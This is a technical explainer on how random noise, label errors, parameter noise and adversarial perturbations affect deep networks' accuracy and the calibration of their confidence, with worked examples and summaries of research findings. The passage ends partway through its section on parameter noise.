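# How noise in data, parameters and adversarial perturbations affects deep networks and the confidence of their predictions

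## What prediction confidence is, and the kinds of noise that disturb it

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which training sets by fitting the network to examples. Such networks sort photographs into categories, read medical scans and, as large language models, write text. Along with its answer, a classifier produces a number between 0 and 1 that users tend to read as the probability that the answer is right. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2023) point out in *A survey of uncertainty in deep neural networks* that a system with reliable uncertainty estimates can ignore its doubtful predictions or pass them to a human expert.

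Both a network's prediction and its confidence can shift when something disturbs the network. For example, a camera sensor may add noise to an image, a chip may store the parameters with fewer digits, or an attacker may alter pixels by amounts too small to notice. Robustness usually means how well a network maintains its performance under such disturbances. It is distinct from confidence, but the two are related because disturbances affect the internal scores from which the network computes its confidence.

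### From scores to confidence

A trained classifier's output depends on the input x and the list θ of all its parameters. For an image, x is the list of pixel values. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build the network from neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The neurons are arranged in layers, each layer feeds the next, and the last one outputs a raw score for every class. These scores are called logits, written z₁ to z_K for K classes, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

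A logit can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The confidence of a prediction is the largest of the network's softmax outputs. Softmax gives these outputs the form of probabilities, but its formula doesn't tie them to how often the network is right.

The softmax output depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged. The margin is the logit of the originally predicted class minus the largest other logit, and the prediction changes if a disturbance pushes it below zero. With two classes, the margin m determines the confidence, which is 1/(1 + exp(−m)). A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88 and a margin of 5 gives 0.993. With K > 2 classes, the confidence also depends on how much probability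 the classes behind the runner-up hold, so the margin only limits it to between 1/(1 + (K−1)exp(−m)) and 1/(1 + exp(−m)). For example, with ten classes and a margin of 2, the confidence can be between 0.45 and 0.88.

The curve also flattens at the top. Raising a two-class margin from 5 to 10 moves the confidence only from 0.993 to 0.99995, so two predictions with nearly equal confidence may differ greatly in how far their margins can fall before the predicted class changes.

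### Calibration and ranking

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the standard definition of calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all its predictions with confidence p, a share p is correct. Out of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. Nobody can check this for every value of p on a finite test set, so the usual measure groups predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares the two averages in each bin. The expected calibration error is the mean gap, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions:

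ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Confidence scores can also be used to rank predictions, for instance to decide which ones a person should check first. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how good the ranking is. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. The AUROC is how often you would win that bet. A value of 1 means the ranking is perfect, 0.5 means it is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means incorrect predictions tend to have higher confidence than correct ones. The AUROC can also measure how well a score separates other pairs of groups, such as familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

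A confidence score can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. Suppose a network makes ten predictions, six of them correct, and gives each correct one a confidence of 0.99 and each wrong one 0.95. Every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 0.97 would separate the two groups. But all ten predictions fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1, where the mean confidence is 0.974 and the accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.374, which is very poor. If the network instead gives all ten predictions a confidence of 0.6, the ECE drops to zero, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 because the correct predictions no longer rank above the wrong ones.

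Guo and colleagues found that the accurate image classifiers of their time were badly calibrated and almost always overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images in 100 classes, a 110-layer network of the ResNet type had an ECE of 16.5%. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, was less accurate but had an ECE of 4.9%. Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider, when they added batch normalization (a step that standardizes the signals inside the network), and when they weakened the penalty on large weights. They did not claim that any of these changes was the cause, but they did offer a mechanism. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, a loss that penalizes low probability on the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can lower this loss further only by raising its confidence. In one of their training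 runs, the network's probabilities on test images got worse by this measure in the late phase, while its test error still fell from 29% to 27%.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number T before the softmax. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities together, so a two-class margin of 2 at T = 2 gives a confidence of 0.73 instead of 0.88. An engineer chooses T by minimizing the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples held out from training. This lowered the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on the much larger ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. A more flexible correction with a full matrix of parameters overfitted the held-out examples and raised the CIFAR-100 ECE to 25.5%.

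Because the temperature T is positive, temperature scaling keeps the largest logit largest and cannot change the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits with this property. They also warn that if the network makes no errors on the held-out set, the best-fitting temperature approaches zero, and if it made none only because the set was small, the correction makes overconfidence worse.

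Temperature scaling does not change how predictions rank by confidence when there are two classes. With three or more, it can reorder them slightly, because the largest probability after rescaling depends on how the other classes share the remainder. For example, an input with probabilities 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 initially ranks above one with 0.70, 0.30 and practically 0, but at T = 2 their confidences become 0.59 and 0.60, and the order flips. A single number fitted to the average gap between confidence and accuracy cannot make a network better at distinguishing its errors from its correct predictions. Temperature scaling also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state explicitly, that the held-out examples come from the same source as the data in later use. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work reporting that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate when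 the data shift.

### Confidence in a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it applies a softmax over its whole vocabulary. The probability of an answer's tokens is thus the nearest relative of a classifier's confidence. Alternatively, a user can ask the model to state how sure it is, in words or as a percentage. The third method is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is correct, while the model itself stays as it was. (One can also sample several answers and count how many agree.)

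Unlike an image classifier's probabilities, token probabilities depend on an answer's wording and context, and a correct answer can lose probability to its own synonyms. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the effect of context using five open models and four question-answering datasets. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probability. After the bare question, the average token score was 0.149 and its AUROC was 0.568. After the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability, the same answers had an average score of 0.732 and an AUROC of 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so whether it ranked answers better than the token score depended on which text came first. The bare-question results also show, like the ten predictions above, that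 better ranking does not guarantee better calibration. Stated confidence ranked answers better than the token score but was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.433 against 0.309.

The confidence that a model states tends to be too high, a result that *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports as consistent across earlier studies. Models also use few distinct values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), 92% of the values stated by Qwen3-32B fell on the five most frequent numbers, which leaves little room for choosing a cut-off. Combining stated confidence with the model's output probabilities partly solves these problems. Instead of taking the digits that the model prints, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages over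 the ten possible first decimals, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

Probes avoid the wording problem, but they require access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Sarfati and colleagues, of the companies Goodfire and Eternis, trained probes on a forecasting model that Eternis had built and obtained a much lower ECE than the model's stated confidence gave. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), however, stated confidence did best for one of three models, and a probe generally did best for the other two. The best measure also varies among models that take images as well as text. With GPT-4o-mini, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) found an ECE below 20% for stated confidence and above 40% for token probability on two benchmarks. With MiniCPM-V-2.6 on another benchmark, token probability did better, at 26% against 37% for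 stated confidence. A language model's reported "confidence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these quantities it is and how it was measured.

### The size of a perturbation

Two measures are standard for the size of a change to a list of numbers, such as pixels or weights. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the entries. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single entry. In an image of 10,000 pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), turning one black pixel white makes a visible dot and has size 1 under both measures. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 is almost invisible and also has an ℓ2 size of 1, since 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, but its ℓ∞ size is only 0.01. A statement that a network withstands perturbations "of size 1" is therefore incomplete without the measure.

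### Sources of disturbance

Noise in the data, noise in the parameters and adversarial perturbations are familiar problems for deep networks, but this list mixes where a disturbance enters with how it is chosen. A random disturbance does not depend on the network it affects, while a worst-case disturbance is the one that does the most damage to a given network within some size limit. Combining the two distinctions gives six cases.

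| Where it enters | Random | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Accidental label errors | Poisoning |
| Input | Sensor noise, blur | Adversarial perturbation of the input |
| Parameters | Rounding, hardware faults | Targeted change to the trained weights |

Most of the literature uses "adversarial" for changes to inputs, but an adversary can also interfere with training or alter the parameters. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) describes poisoning as an attack during training that gradually shifts the decision boundary, the border between regions where the network predicts different classes. Argonne National Laboratory's *Should we be perturbed about deep learning*, the abstract of a talk, introduces the "stealth attack", a targeted and undetectable change to a trained network's parameters.

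Published papers classify perturbations in different ways. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, call perturbations of the input external and perturbations of the parameters internal. They write the network's output as P(y | x, θ, ω), the probability of class y when a perturbation ω acts on x, θ or both, so the two kinds can be compared on one scale. Their terms identify where a perturbation enters but not how it arises. Classifying perturbations by how they arise is more common. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, separate robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to unintended corruption, and treat both as robustness to changes in the input. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) comes closer to the threefold division into data noise, parameter noise and adversarial perturbations. It first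 defines robustness as insensitivity to inaccurate parameters, then names adversarial and natural perturbations as the two main branches of research.

Gawlikowski and colleagues trace uncertainty to five factors: variability in the real world, measurement errors (including wrong labels), errors in the network's design, errors in its training, and unknown data. They don't include adversarial attacks among the five, although their survey mentions them elsewhere as an obstacle to deployment. Unknown data falls outside the table above because it need not involve any disturbance. For example, a network that knows only cats and dogs must classify a bird as one or the other, even if the picture is perfectly clean.

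The meaning of a robustness test result depends on whether the noise is random or worst-case. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over a range of corruptions that are the same for every classifier, and adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that small, "classifier-tailored" perturbations can produce. A classifier can have high average accuracy even if its worst-case accuracy is close to zero. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) advises evaluators to report both figures, and to run the worst-case test even where an attack is unlikely, since it may expose weaknesses that random trials miss.

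### A linear example

These quantities are easy to compute by hand for a very small classifier with two classes, A and B, and an input image of 10,000 pixels. Half of the pixels have a weight of +0.01 and the other half have a weight of −0.01. The logit of class A is the weighted sum of the pixels, w·x, and the logit of class B is always 0, so the margin is w·x whenever the network predicts A.

If each pixel is 0.5 plus 0.02 times the sign of its weight, the image is a nearly even grey, with pixels at 0.52 and 0.48. The grey level of 0.5 contributes nothing to the margin, because the positive weights add 25 and the negative ones subtract 25. Each pixel's deviation from 0.5 has the same sign as its weight, so it adds 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the margin. The 10,000 pixels together give a margin of 2, and the network predicts A with a confidence of 0.88.

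The parameters θ here are just the 10,000 weights, and the margin depends on weights and pixels in the same way, as the two factors of a product. But the weights have an ℓ2 length of 1, while the pixels have one of about 50. The effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a perturbation of ℓ2 size 10, five times the margin, but it leaves the margin at exactly 2 because the effects at pixels with positive and negative weights cancel.

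## Noise in the data

Noise can enter the data during training or at test time. Wrong labels in the training set alter the parameters the network learns, so they can affect every prediction it later makes. Noise in a test input affects only the prediction for that input.

### Testing a network on noisy inputs

A noise test requires a trained network, labelled examples held out from training, and a way to generate noise. For images, the noise is usually Gaussian. The tester draws a random number for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, adds it to the pixel's value, and clips any result outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The network then classifies the noisy images, and the tester records its accuracy and mean confidence. Repeating this with increasing values of σ gives one curve for accuracy and one for confidence.

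If mean confidence falls along with accuracy, the network's confidence still reflects how often it is right. If accuracy falls faster, the network is overconfident on noisy images, even if it was well calibrated on clean ones. Neither accuracy nor mean confidence shows how many individual predictions change, because noise can correct some errors while causing others. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* also measures a flip probability, which for Gaussian noise is the share of slightly noisy images that the network classifies differently from the clean original.

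### Why independent pixel noise has little effect

For a linear classifier, the effect of Gaussian noise follows from a short calculation. Write the noise as a list η with one independent entry per pixel. The new margin is w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η, so the noise moves the margin by w·η. Each term wᵢηᵢ of this sum is normally distributed with standard deviation σ|wᵢ|. The variances of independent terms add up, so w·η is also normally distributed, with variance

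σ²w₁² + σ²w₂² + … = σ²‖w‖₂²

and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. If the original margin is m, the prediction changes with probability Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖₂)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

The 10,000-pixel classifier from the previous section has ‖w‖₂ = 1 and a margin of 2. Noise with σ = 0.05 is 2.5 times as large as the deviations of 0.02 that distinguish the image from plain grey, and its total ℓ2 size is about 5. But it typically moves the margin by only about 0.05, which keeps the confidence between 0.875 and 0.886. To change the prediction, the noise would have to move the margin by 40 standard deviations. For 1% of draws to change it, σ would have to be 0.86, nearly the whole range from black to white.

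The classifier withstands the noise because it adds up many pixels. Unlike the image's own deviations from grey, the noise pushes the margin up at some pixels and down at others. This protection depends on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, worked out what happens for any Gaussian noise. They start from a noise pattern v with a total variance of 1 and ask how far one must scale it up before the prediction changes with probability ε. They compare this scale with the distance to the decision boundary, which is the length of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. In the example this distance is 2. For a linear classifier, the ratio of the two is, up to constants that depend only on ε,

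‖w‖₂ / (standard deviation of w·v)

For independent noise of equal strength in all d pixels, the ratio is √d, or 100 in the example. With ε = 1%, their constants give a necessary noise size between 66 and 220, and the exact calculation above gives 86. If half of the noise's total variance lies along w, the ratio falls to 1.4, and noise with a typical size of 1.2 changes the prediction in 1% of draws. Random noise therefore has little effect only when it is spread over many directions that the classifier ignores.

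The argument extends to uniform noise under a similar condition. A linear classifier that depends on a single pixel does not average the noise across pixels, so uniform noise of a given ℓ∞ size can reach the boundary about as easily as the worst possible change of that size.

Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, but Franceschi and colleagues show that similar bounds hold if the boundary near an image is almost flat, meaning that it fits between two parallel planes that are close together. They cite earlier measurements indicating that the boundaries of trained image networks look nearly flat along random directions. In their experiments, the bounds accurately predicted the robustness of deep image classifiers, including their high tolerance of quantization, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels.

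### What sensor noise does to confidence scores

Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, measured how noise changes the confidence of real networks. They wanted to detect, without labels, when a classifier in use receives images unlike those it was set up for. Their method records the network's confidence scores under normal conditions, then compares them with its scores on a batch of new images. The comparison uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores. With a batch of 1,000 images and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a gap of about 0.05 triggers an alarm.

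To imitate a noisy camera sensor, they added Gaussian noise to 100,000 ImageNet test images, with standard deviations from 5 to 100 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. At σ = 5, VGG19 and NASNetAlarge gave scores so similar to those for clean images that the test could not detect the noise even in large batches. For NASNetAlarge, the noise was also almost undetectable at σ = 10, which is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and close to the noise in the linear example. As the noise grew, the networks gave fewer scores near the top of the range, and the test eventually detected it reliably for all five networks.

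Sun and Lampert used no labels, so they did not measure accuracy. The distribution of confidence scores would stay the same if the noise did not affect any prediction, but also if some predictions became wrong without becoming less confident, or if gains and losses in confidence cancelled out.

Other camera faults had larger effects. The test reliably detected an effect of blur on all five networks. Most were already affected when 1% of the pixels turned pure black or white. NASNetAlarge tolerated 1%, but its confidence fell as the share of defective pixels rose to 60%, and increased again beyond that. When the image consisted entirely of random black and white pixels, it was more confident overall than on undisturbed photographs and always predicted "window screen".

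An alarm for low average confidence would miss such cases. Sun and Lampert found the same problem with clean pictures of animals absent from the training classes. The networks were more confident on average on photographs of bobcats than on ordinary test images. Tests for a drop in mean confidence never raised an alarm, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected every batch of 1,000.

### A bound on the error under noise

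Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, summarize the noise test with a single number, θ, for each noise strength. They add Gaussian noise to the whole test set many times and compute the network's error each time. They then look for the smallest θ such that the error stays below θ in at least 95% of the repetitions. A smaller θ means a more robust network. The method treats the network as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs.

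For classifiers, their error measure is a version of the Brier score. It is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is written as 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. The halving gives the worst possible prediction a score of 1. The score rises when a correct prediction loses confidence, even if the predicted class, and therefore the accuracy, stays the same. A correct two-class prediction scores 0.014 with a confidence of 0.88 and 0.16 with a confidence of 0.6.

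Small networks were tested on five data sets, with the noise in each input set in proportion to that input's standard deviation. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, the network classified 97.9% of the clean images correctly and had a Brier score of 0.0137. The Brier score doubled at a noise level of σ = 0.15 when all pixels were noisy, and at σ = 0.46 when each pixel had a one-in-four chance of being noisy. As the noise increases, the error grows slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off once the noise has obscured the digit.

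Comparisons between the data sets need care, because Levene and Harris divide θ by the error on clean data. A network that predicts heart disease has a clean error of 0.106, about four times the MNIST network's error after it has doubled, yet it looks much better than MNIST because its own error doesn't double even at σ = 1. Their overall ranking also rescales every curve to the same height. It places a network that estimates cancer mortality in the United States from the calendar year first and MNIST last, although the mortality network's error doubles at σ = 0.055, a lower noise level than for any other network. An engineer choosing between networks would learn more from the unscaled errors at the noise levels expected in use.

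### Common corruptions

Real photographs suffer from much more than independent pixel noise. Fog, blur and image compression change neighbouring pixels together, so the averaging in the linear example offers less protection against them. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels)
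- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how a network handles unfamiliar ones. Earlier studies they cite found that training on one kind of blur is not enough for a network to handle other kinds.

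Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages a network's error relative to AlexNet's over all 15 corruption types, so AlexNet scores 100%. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, has an mCE of 76.7%, meaning it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet under corruption. Its error relative to AlexNet's is 57% for brightness, 80% for Gaussian noise and 89% for frosted glass.

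ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet more on clean images, where its error rate is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. A low mCE may therefore only reflect a network that is more accurate overall. Suppose one network's error rises from 40% on clean images to 50% on corrupted ones, and another's rises from 20% to 45%. The second network makes fewer errors on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error by 25 percentage points, compared with 10 for the first. The benchmark's relative mCE measures this increase by subtracting each network's clean error before dividing. By this measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

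Robustness to noise also depends on the type of network. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 existing designs under matched conditions. At comparable sizes, convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, withstood natural noise better than transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The five best designs on ImageNet-C were all convolutional. However, the transformers did better against adversarial perturbations.

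More recent image models still lose accuracy under heavy corruption. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a large network that learned its image features without labels had the best ImageNet-C robustness among the models compared. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small transformers, sped up by discarding or merging image patches. At the highest severity, they averaged 47–51% accuracy on one harder successor to ImageNet-C and 41–43% on another. Accuracy varied widely by type of corruption, and was above 60% for one type of smooth noise ("brownish noise") but below 17% for bit errors, which corrupt the stored image file. Because these networks are small, these results are weak evidence of the best that current systems can do.

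CLIP, a model that matches images with text, has particular trouble with pixel noise. *Mint* (2025), which adapts CLIP to the test images as they arrive, reports accuracy on corrupted versions of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 86.4% under changed brightness but only 57.9% under Gaussian noise and 52.3% under impulse noise. On ImageNet-C, *SwordBench* (2026) found that CLIP's accuracy visibly declined from severity 3 for Gaussian noise and from severity 4 for shot noise. It left out severity 5, the highest level, because the corruption often hides the object. Some errors at that level are therefore unavoidable, and a model should have low confidence in its predictions for such images.

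Text has no direct equivalent of σ because a letter can't be shifted by a small numerical amount. To test language models, researchers instead add typos, reword a prompt or change its layout, and check whether the answers change. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only formatting details such as spacing, separators and capital letters. With the open model LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats that meant the same thing. This is the largest gap reported in the paper, from a model that is now old, and it doesn't show how common the problem is.

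### Noise in random networks

Mathematicians have proved that random noise can severely disrupt a deep network, but only for untrained networks. *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist, 2023) studies a simplified network whose input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1. Every layer has n neurons, and each neuron outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the previous layer. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution. A final function turns the last layer into an answer of +1 or −1. The noise flips each input value independently with a small probability ε.

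The definitions of noise sensitivity and noise stability come from the theory of such functions. A family of networks is noise sensitive if, for any fixed ε above zero, the answers to the original and the noisy input become uncorrelated as n grows. It is noise stable if the probability of a changed answer approaches zero as ε does, uniformly in n. The main theorem is that these random networks are noise sensitive if their depth grows without limit as n does. They are noise stable if their depth stays bounded and the final function is itself noise stable.

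The proof follows the difference between the two inputs from layer to layer. If the values in one layer differ in a share v of places, each neuron in the next layer differs with probability

g(v) = (2/π) · arctan √(v / (1 − v))

For small v, this is much larger than v. Starting from a difference of 1%, the expected share in a very wide network grows to 6%, 16%, 26%, 34%, 40%, 44% and 46% over seven layers. It then approaches 50%, the share expected for two independent series of coin flips. With a fixed number of layers, a small enough initial difference is still small at the end, but no nonzero difference stays small as the number of layers keeps growing.

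In sufficiently deep networks of this kind, changing a single input value can flip the network's answer. If the final function gives opposite answers for opposite inputs, about half of all possible single-value changes do so.

*Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks* (Jonasson, 2026) extends the theorem to networks whose neurons also add a random constant (a bias), under a mild condition on how the original and noisy inputs are related. These networks remain sensitive to noise at depths from slightly more than log log n layers up to a number that grows exponentially with √n. With biases, the difference between the two signals settles below 50%. If the biases vary as much as the weighted sums do, it settles at about 21%, so across many random networks the two inputs receive the same answer about 79% of the time. They agree this often because each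 random network favours one of the two answers regardless of the input, rather than because the inputs are similar. Within any one network, the answer to the original input gives almost no information about the answer to the noisy one.

These theorems describe typical networks before training and don't account for how training changes the weights. Jonasson and colleagues describe their setting as fairly far removed from practice. They also examined one simple form of dependence between weights, which makes deep networks noise stable if it is strong enough. This is only a stand-in for what training does, but it shows that the result depends on the weights being independent. The sign function is also much more abrupt than the functions that practical networks use. Sun and Lampert's experiments fit this reading, because weak noise caused no detectable change in the confidence of a trained VGG19,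 which has 19 layers.

### Wrong labels in the training data

Training data contain errors too, especially in large collections gathered automatically from the web. To test how far a network can fit such errors, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, assigned random labels to all the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Standard image networks still learned to reproduce all the training labels. Since the labels were unrelated to the pictures, the networks could only have memorised them, and on test images they did no better than guessing. Common techniques against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights, did not prevent the memorisation.

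A second 2017 study, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST for every correctly labelled one, and their networks still classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly.

The two results are compatible because the labels in Rolnick and colleagues' experiment still slightly favored the correct class. Out of every 101 labels, one is correct by design and about 10 of the 100 random ones are correct by chance, since there are ten digits. The correct label therefore appears about 11 times, or 10.9%, and each wrong label about 10 times, or 9.9%. With enough examples, a network can learn this small difference, and it only needs to rank the correct class first to get the answer right. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the labels were fully random, so no class had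 this advantage. Their result shows that networks can memorize labels, and Rolnick and colleagues' result shows that networks can also learn a weak pattern when the data set is large.

The same reasoning indicates that wrong labels affect calibration in a direction that depends on whether the network memorises them. The negative log-likelihood is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the label frequencies. A network that learned exactly the frequencies in the diluted MNIST data would have a confidence of about 0.11 but be right more than 90% of the time, so its ECE would be about 0.8, entirely from underconfidence. If 20% of the labels were wrong, which is a more ordinary rate, a network that learned the frequencies would have a confidence of about 0.8 on easy images that it nearly always classifies correctly.

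Memorisation instead raises confidence. To reproduce a wrong label, the network must give it more probability than the true class, and the mechanism that Guo and colleagues proposed for overconfidence then makes the network confident in the wrong label. If this high confidence carries over to test images while the memorised errors lower accuracy, the gap between confidence and accuracy widens.

Temperature scaling cannot fix this properly if the held-out labels also contain errors. Suppose a network is right 95% of the time and 10% of the held-out labels are wrong, independently of the network's own errors. Its predictions then agree with the labels only about 86% of the time. Matching the average confidence to this figure makes the network underconfident by about nine percentage points, and an ECE computed on the same labels would not reveal this underconfidence.

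### Wrong labels and unfamiliar data

Wrong labels can also make a model's accuracy on familiar data a misleading guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Across many data sets, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to have higher accuracy on data from a different source. This pattern, known as accuracy on the line, suggests that one can choose a model for unfamiliar data by testing it on familiar data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that the correlation can turn negative when models memorise wrong labels.

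Sanyal and colleagues first experimented on Colored MNIST, where the network had to decide whether a digit was below 5 and the digit's colour was correlated with the label. They flipped a share of the training labels and trained a small network until it reproduced all the labels, including the flipped ones. The unfamiliar test data had correct labels and a weaker correlation between colour and label. When few labels were flipped, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data rose together, but when many were flipped, the models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data.

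They found the same reversal in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, where the geographic region was a misleading clue to the type of object in the picture. With 50% label noise, the correlation was negative among networks that reached 100% training accuracy. It was positive among networks trained on correct labels, and less strongly positive among networks that saw the wrong labels but did not fit all of them because the researchers had stopped training early, used stronger penalties or made the networks narrower. In these data sets, the reversal did not occur without the misleading clues, but the clues alone did not cause it.

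A theorem for linear classifiers suggests why. It distinguishes relevant features, which determine the true label, from nuisance features, which do not. To reproduce a wrong label, a classifier has to put weight on nuisance features that happen to single out the mislabelled example. These weights can be too small to matter on familiar data, but their effects add up if the nuisance features all shift in new data and the shift tends to oppose the weights.

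Suppose a classifier has a margin of 2 and gives 1,000 nuisance features a weight of 0.01 each. In new data, each of these features falls by 0.3 on average, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. The average shift lowers the margin by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 3, which is enough to change the prediction. The random variation gives the margin a standard deviation of only 0.01 × √1,000 = 0.32. By the theorem, the probability of error is at least 99.3%. Independent noise of the same strength without the average shift would hardly ever change the prediction, for the same reason as in the example with 10,000 pixels.

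More training data may not help, because at a fixed rate of label errors a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments with linear classifiers, the classifier relied on more nuisance features as the training set grew, and its accuracy rose on familiar data but fell on unfamiliar data. An engineer who tested only on held-out data from the original source would see the improvement and miss the decline.

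## Noise in the parameters

Training sets a network's parameters, but hardware, rounding and faults can change them afterwards. A changed weight, like a wrong label in the training data, can affect every later prediction until someone restores the weight.

### Where parameter noise comes from

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg et al., 2026) studies analog accelerators, which represent each weight by the electrical conductance of a memory device. These chips could use less energy than digital processors, but circuit noise, manufacturing variation and drift alter the conductances and so the weights. Engineers scale the weights to fit the devices' limited range, which makes the errors proportional to the largest weight. Making all the weights larger doesn't help, because the errors grow by the same factor.

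On digital chips, the most common source is quantization, which saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, splits the weights into groups and rounds each one to a multiple of a step

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

where b is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group. With 8 bits, the step is 1/127 of the largest weight. With 4 bits it is 1/7, so any weight smaller than 1/14 of the largest becomes zero.

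A high-energy particle or an ageing component can also flip a stored bit, which may change a weight by a tiny fraction or by many orders of magnitude. *ReaLM* (2025) excludes memory faults because error-correcting codes can handle them, and focuses on temporary faults in the computation.

Two training runs on the same data end with different weights if they start from different random weights. Jacobson and colleagues trained the same image network three times on CIFAR-100. Without noise, the mean accuracy was 79.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points between runs. Under strong weight noise, the mean fell to 47.1% and the standard deviation rose to 3.6 points. Networks with nearly equal accuracy without noise can therefore differ in how much noise they tolerate.

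### Testing a network with noisy weights

The test resembles the one for noisy inputs, except that researchers add the random numbers to the weights and run the whole labelled test set through the altered network. They then restore the original weights, repeat the procedure with new random numbers, and average accuracy and confidence over many repetitions.

Every test input is run with the same random draw of parameter noise, so adding more test inputs cannot replace testing more draws. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with two separate draws of noise of the same strength. On the same 1,200 questions, the model answered 38.6% correctly with one draw and 33.4% with the other.

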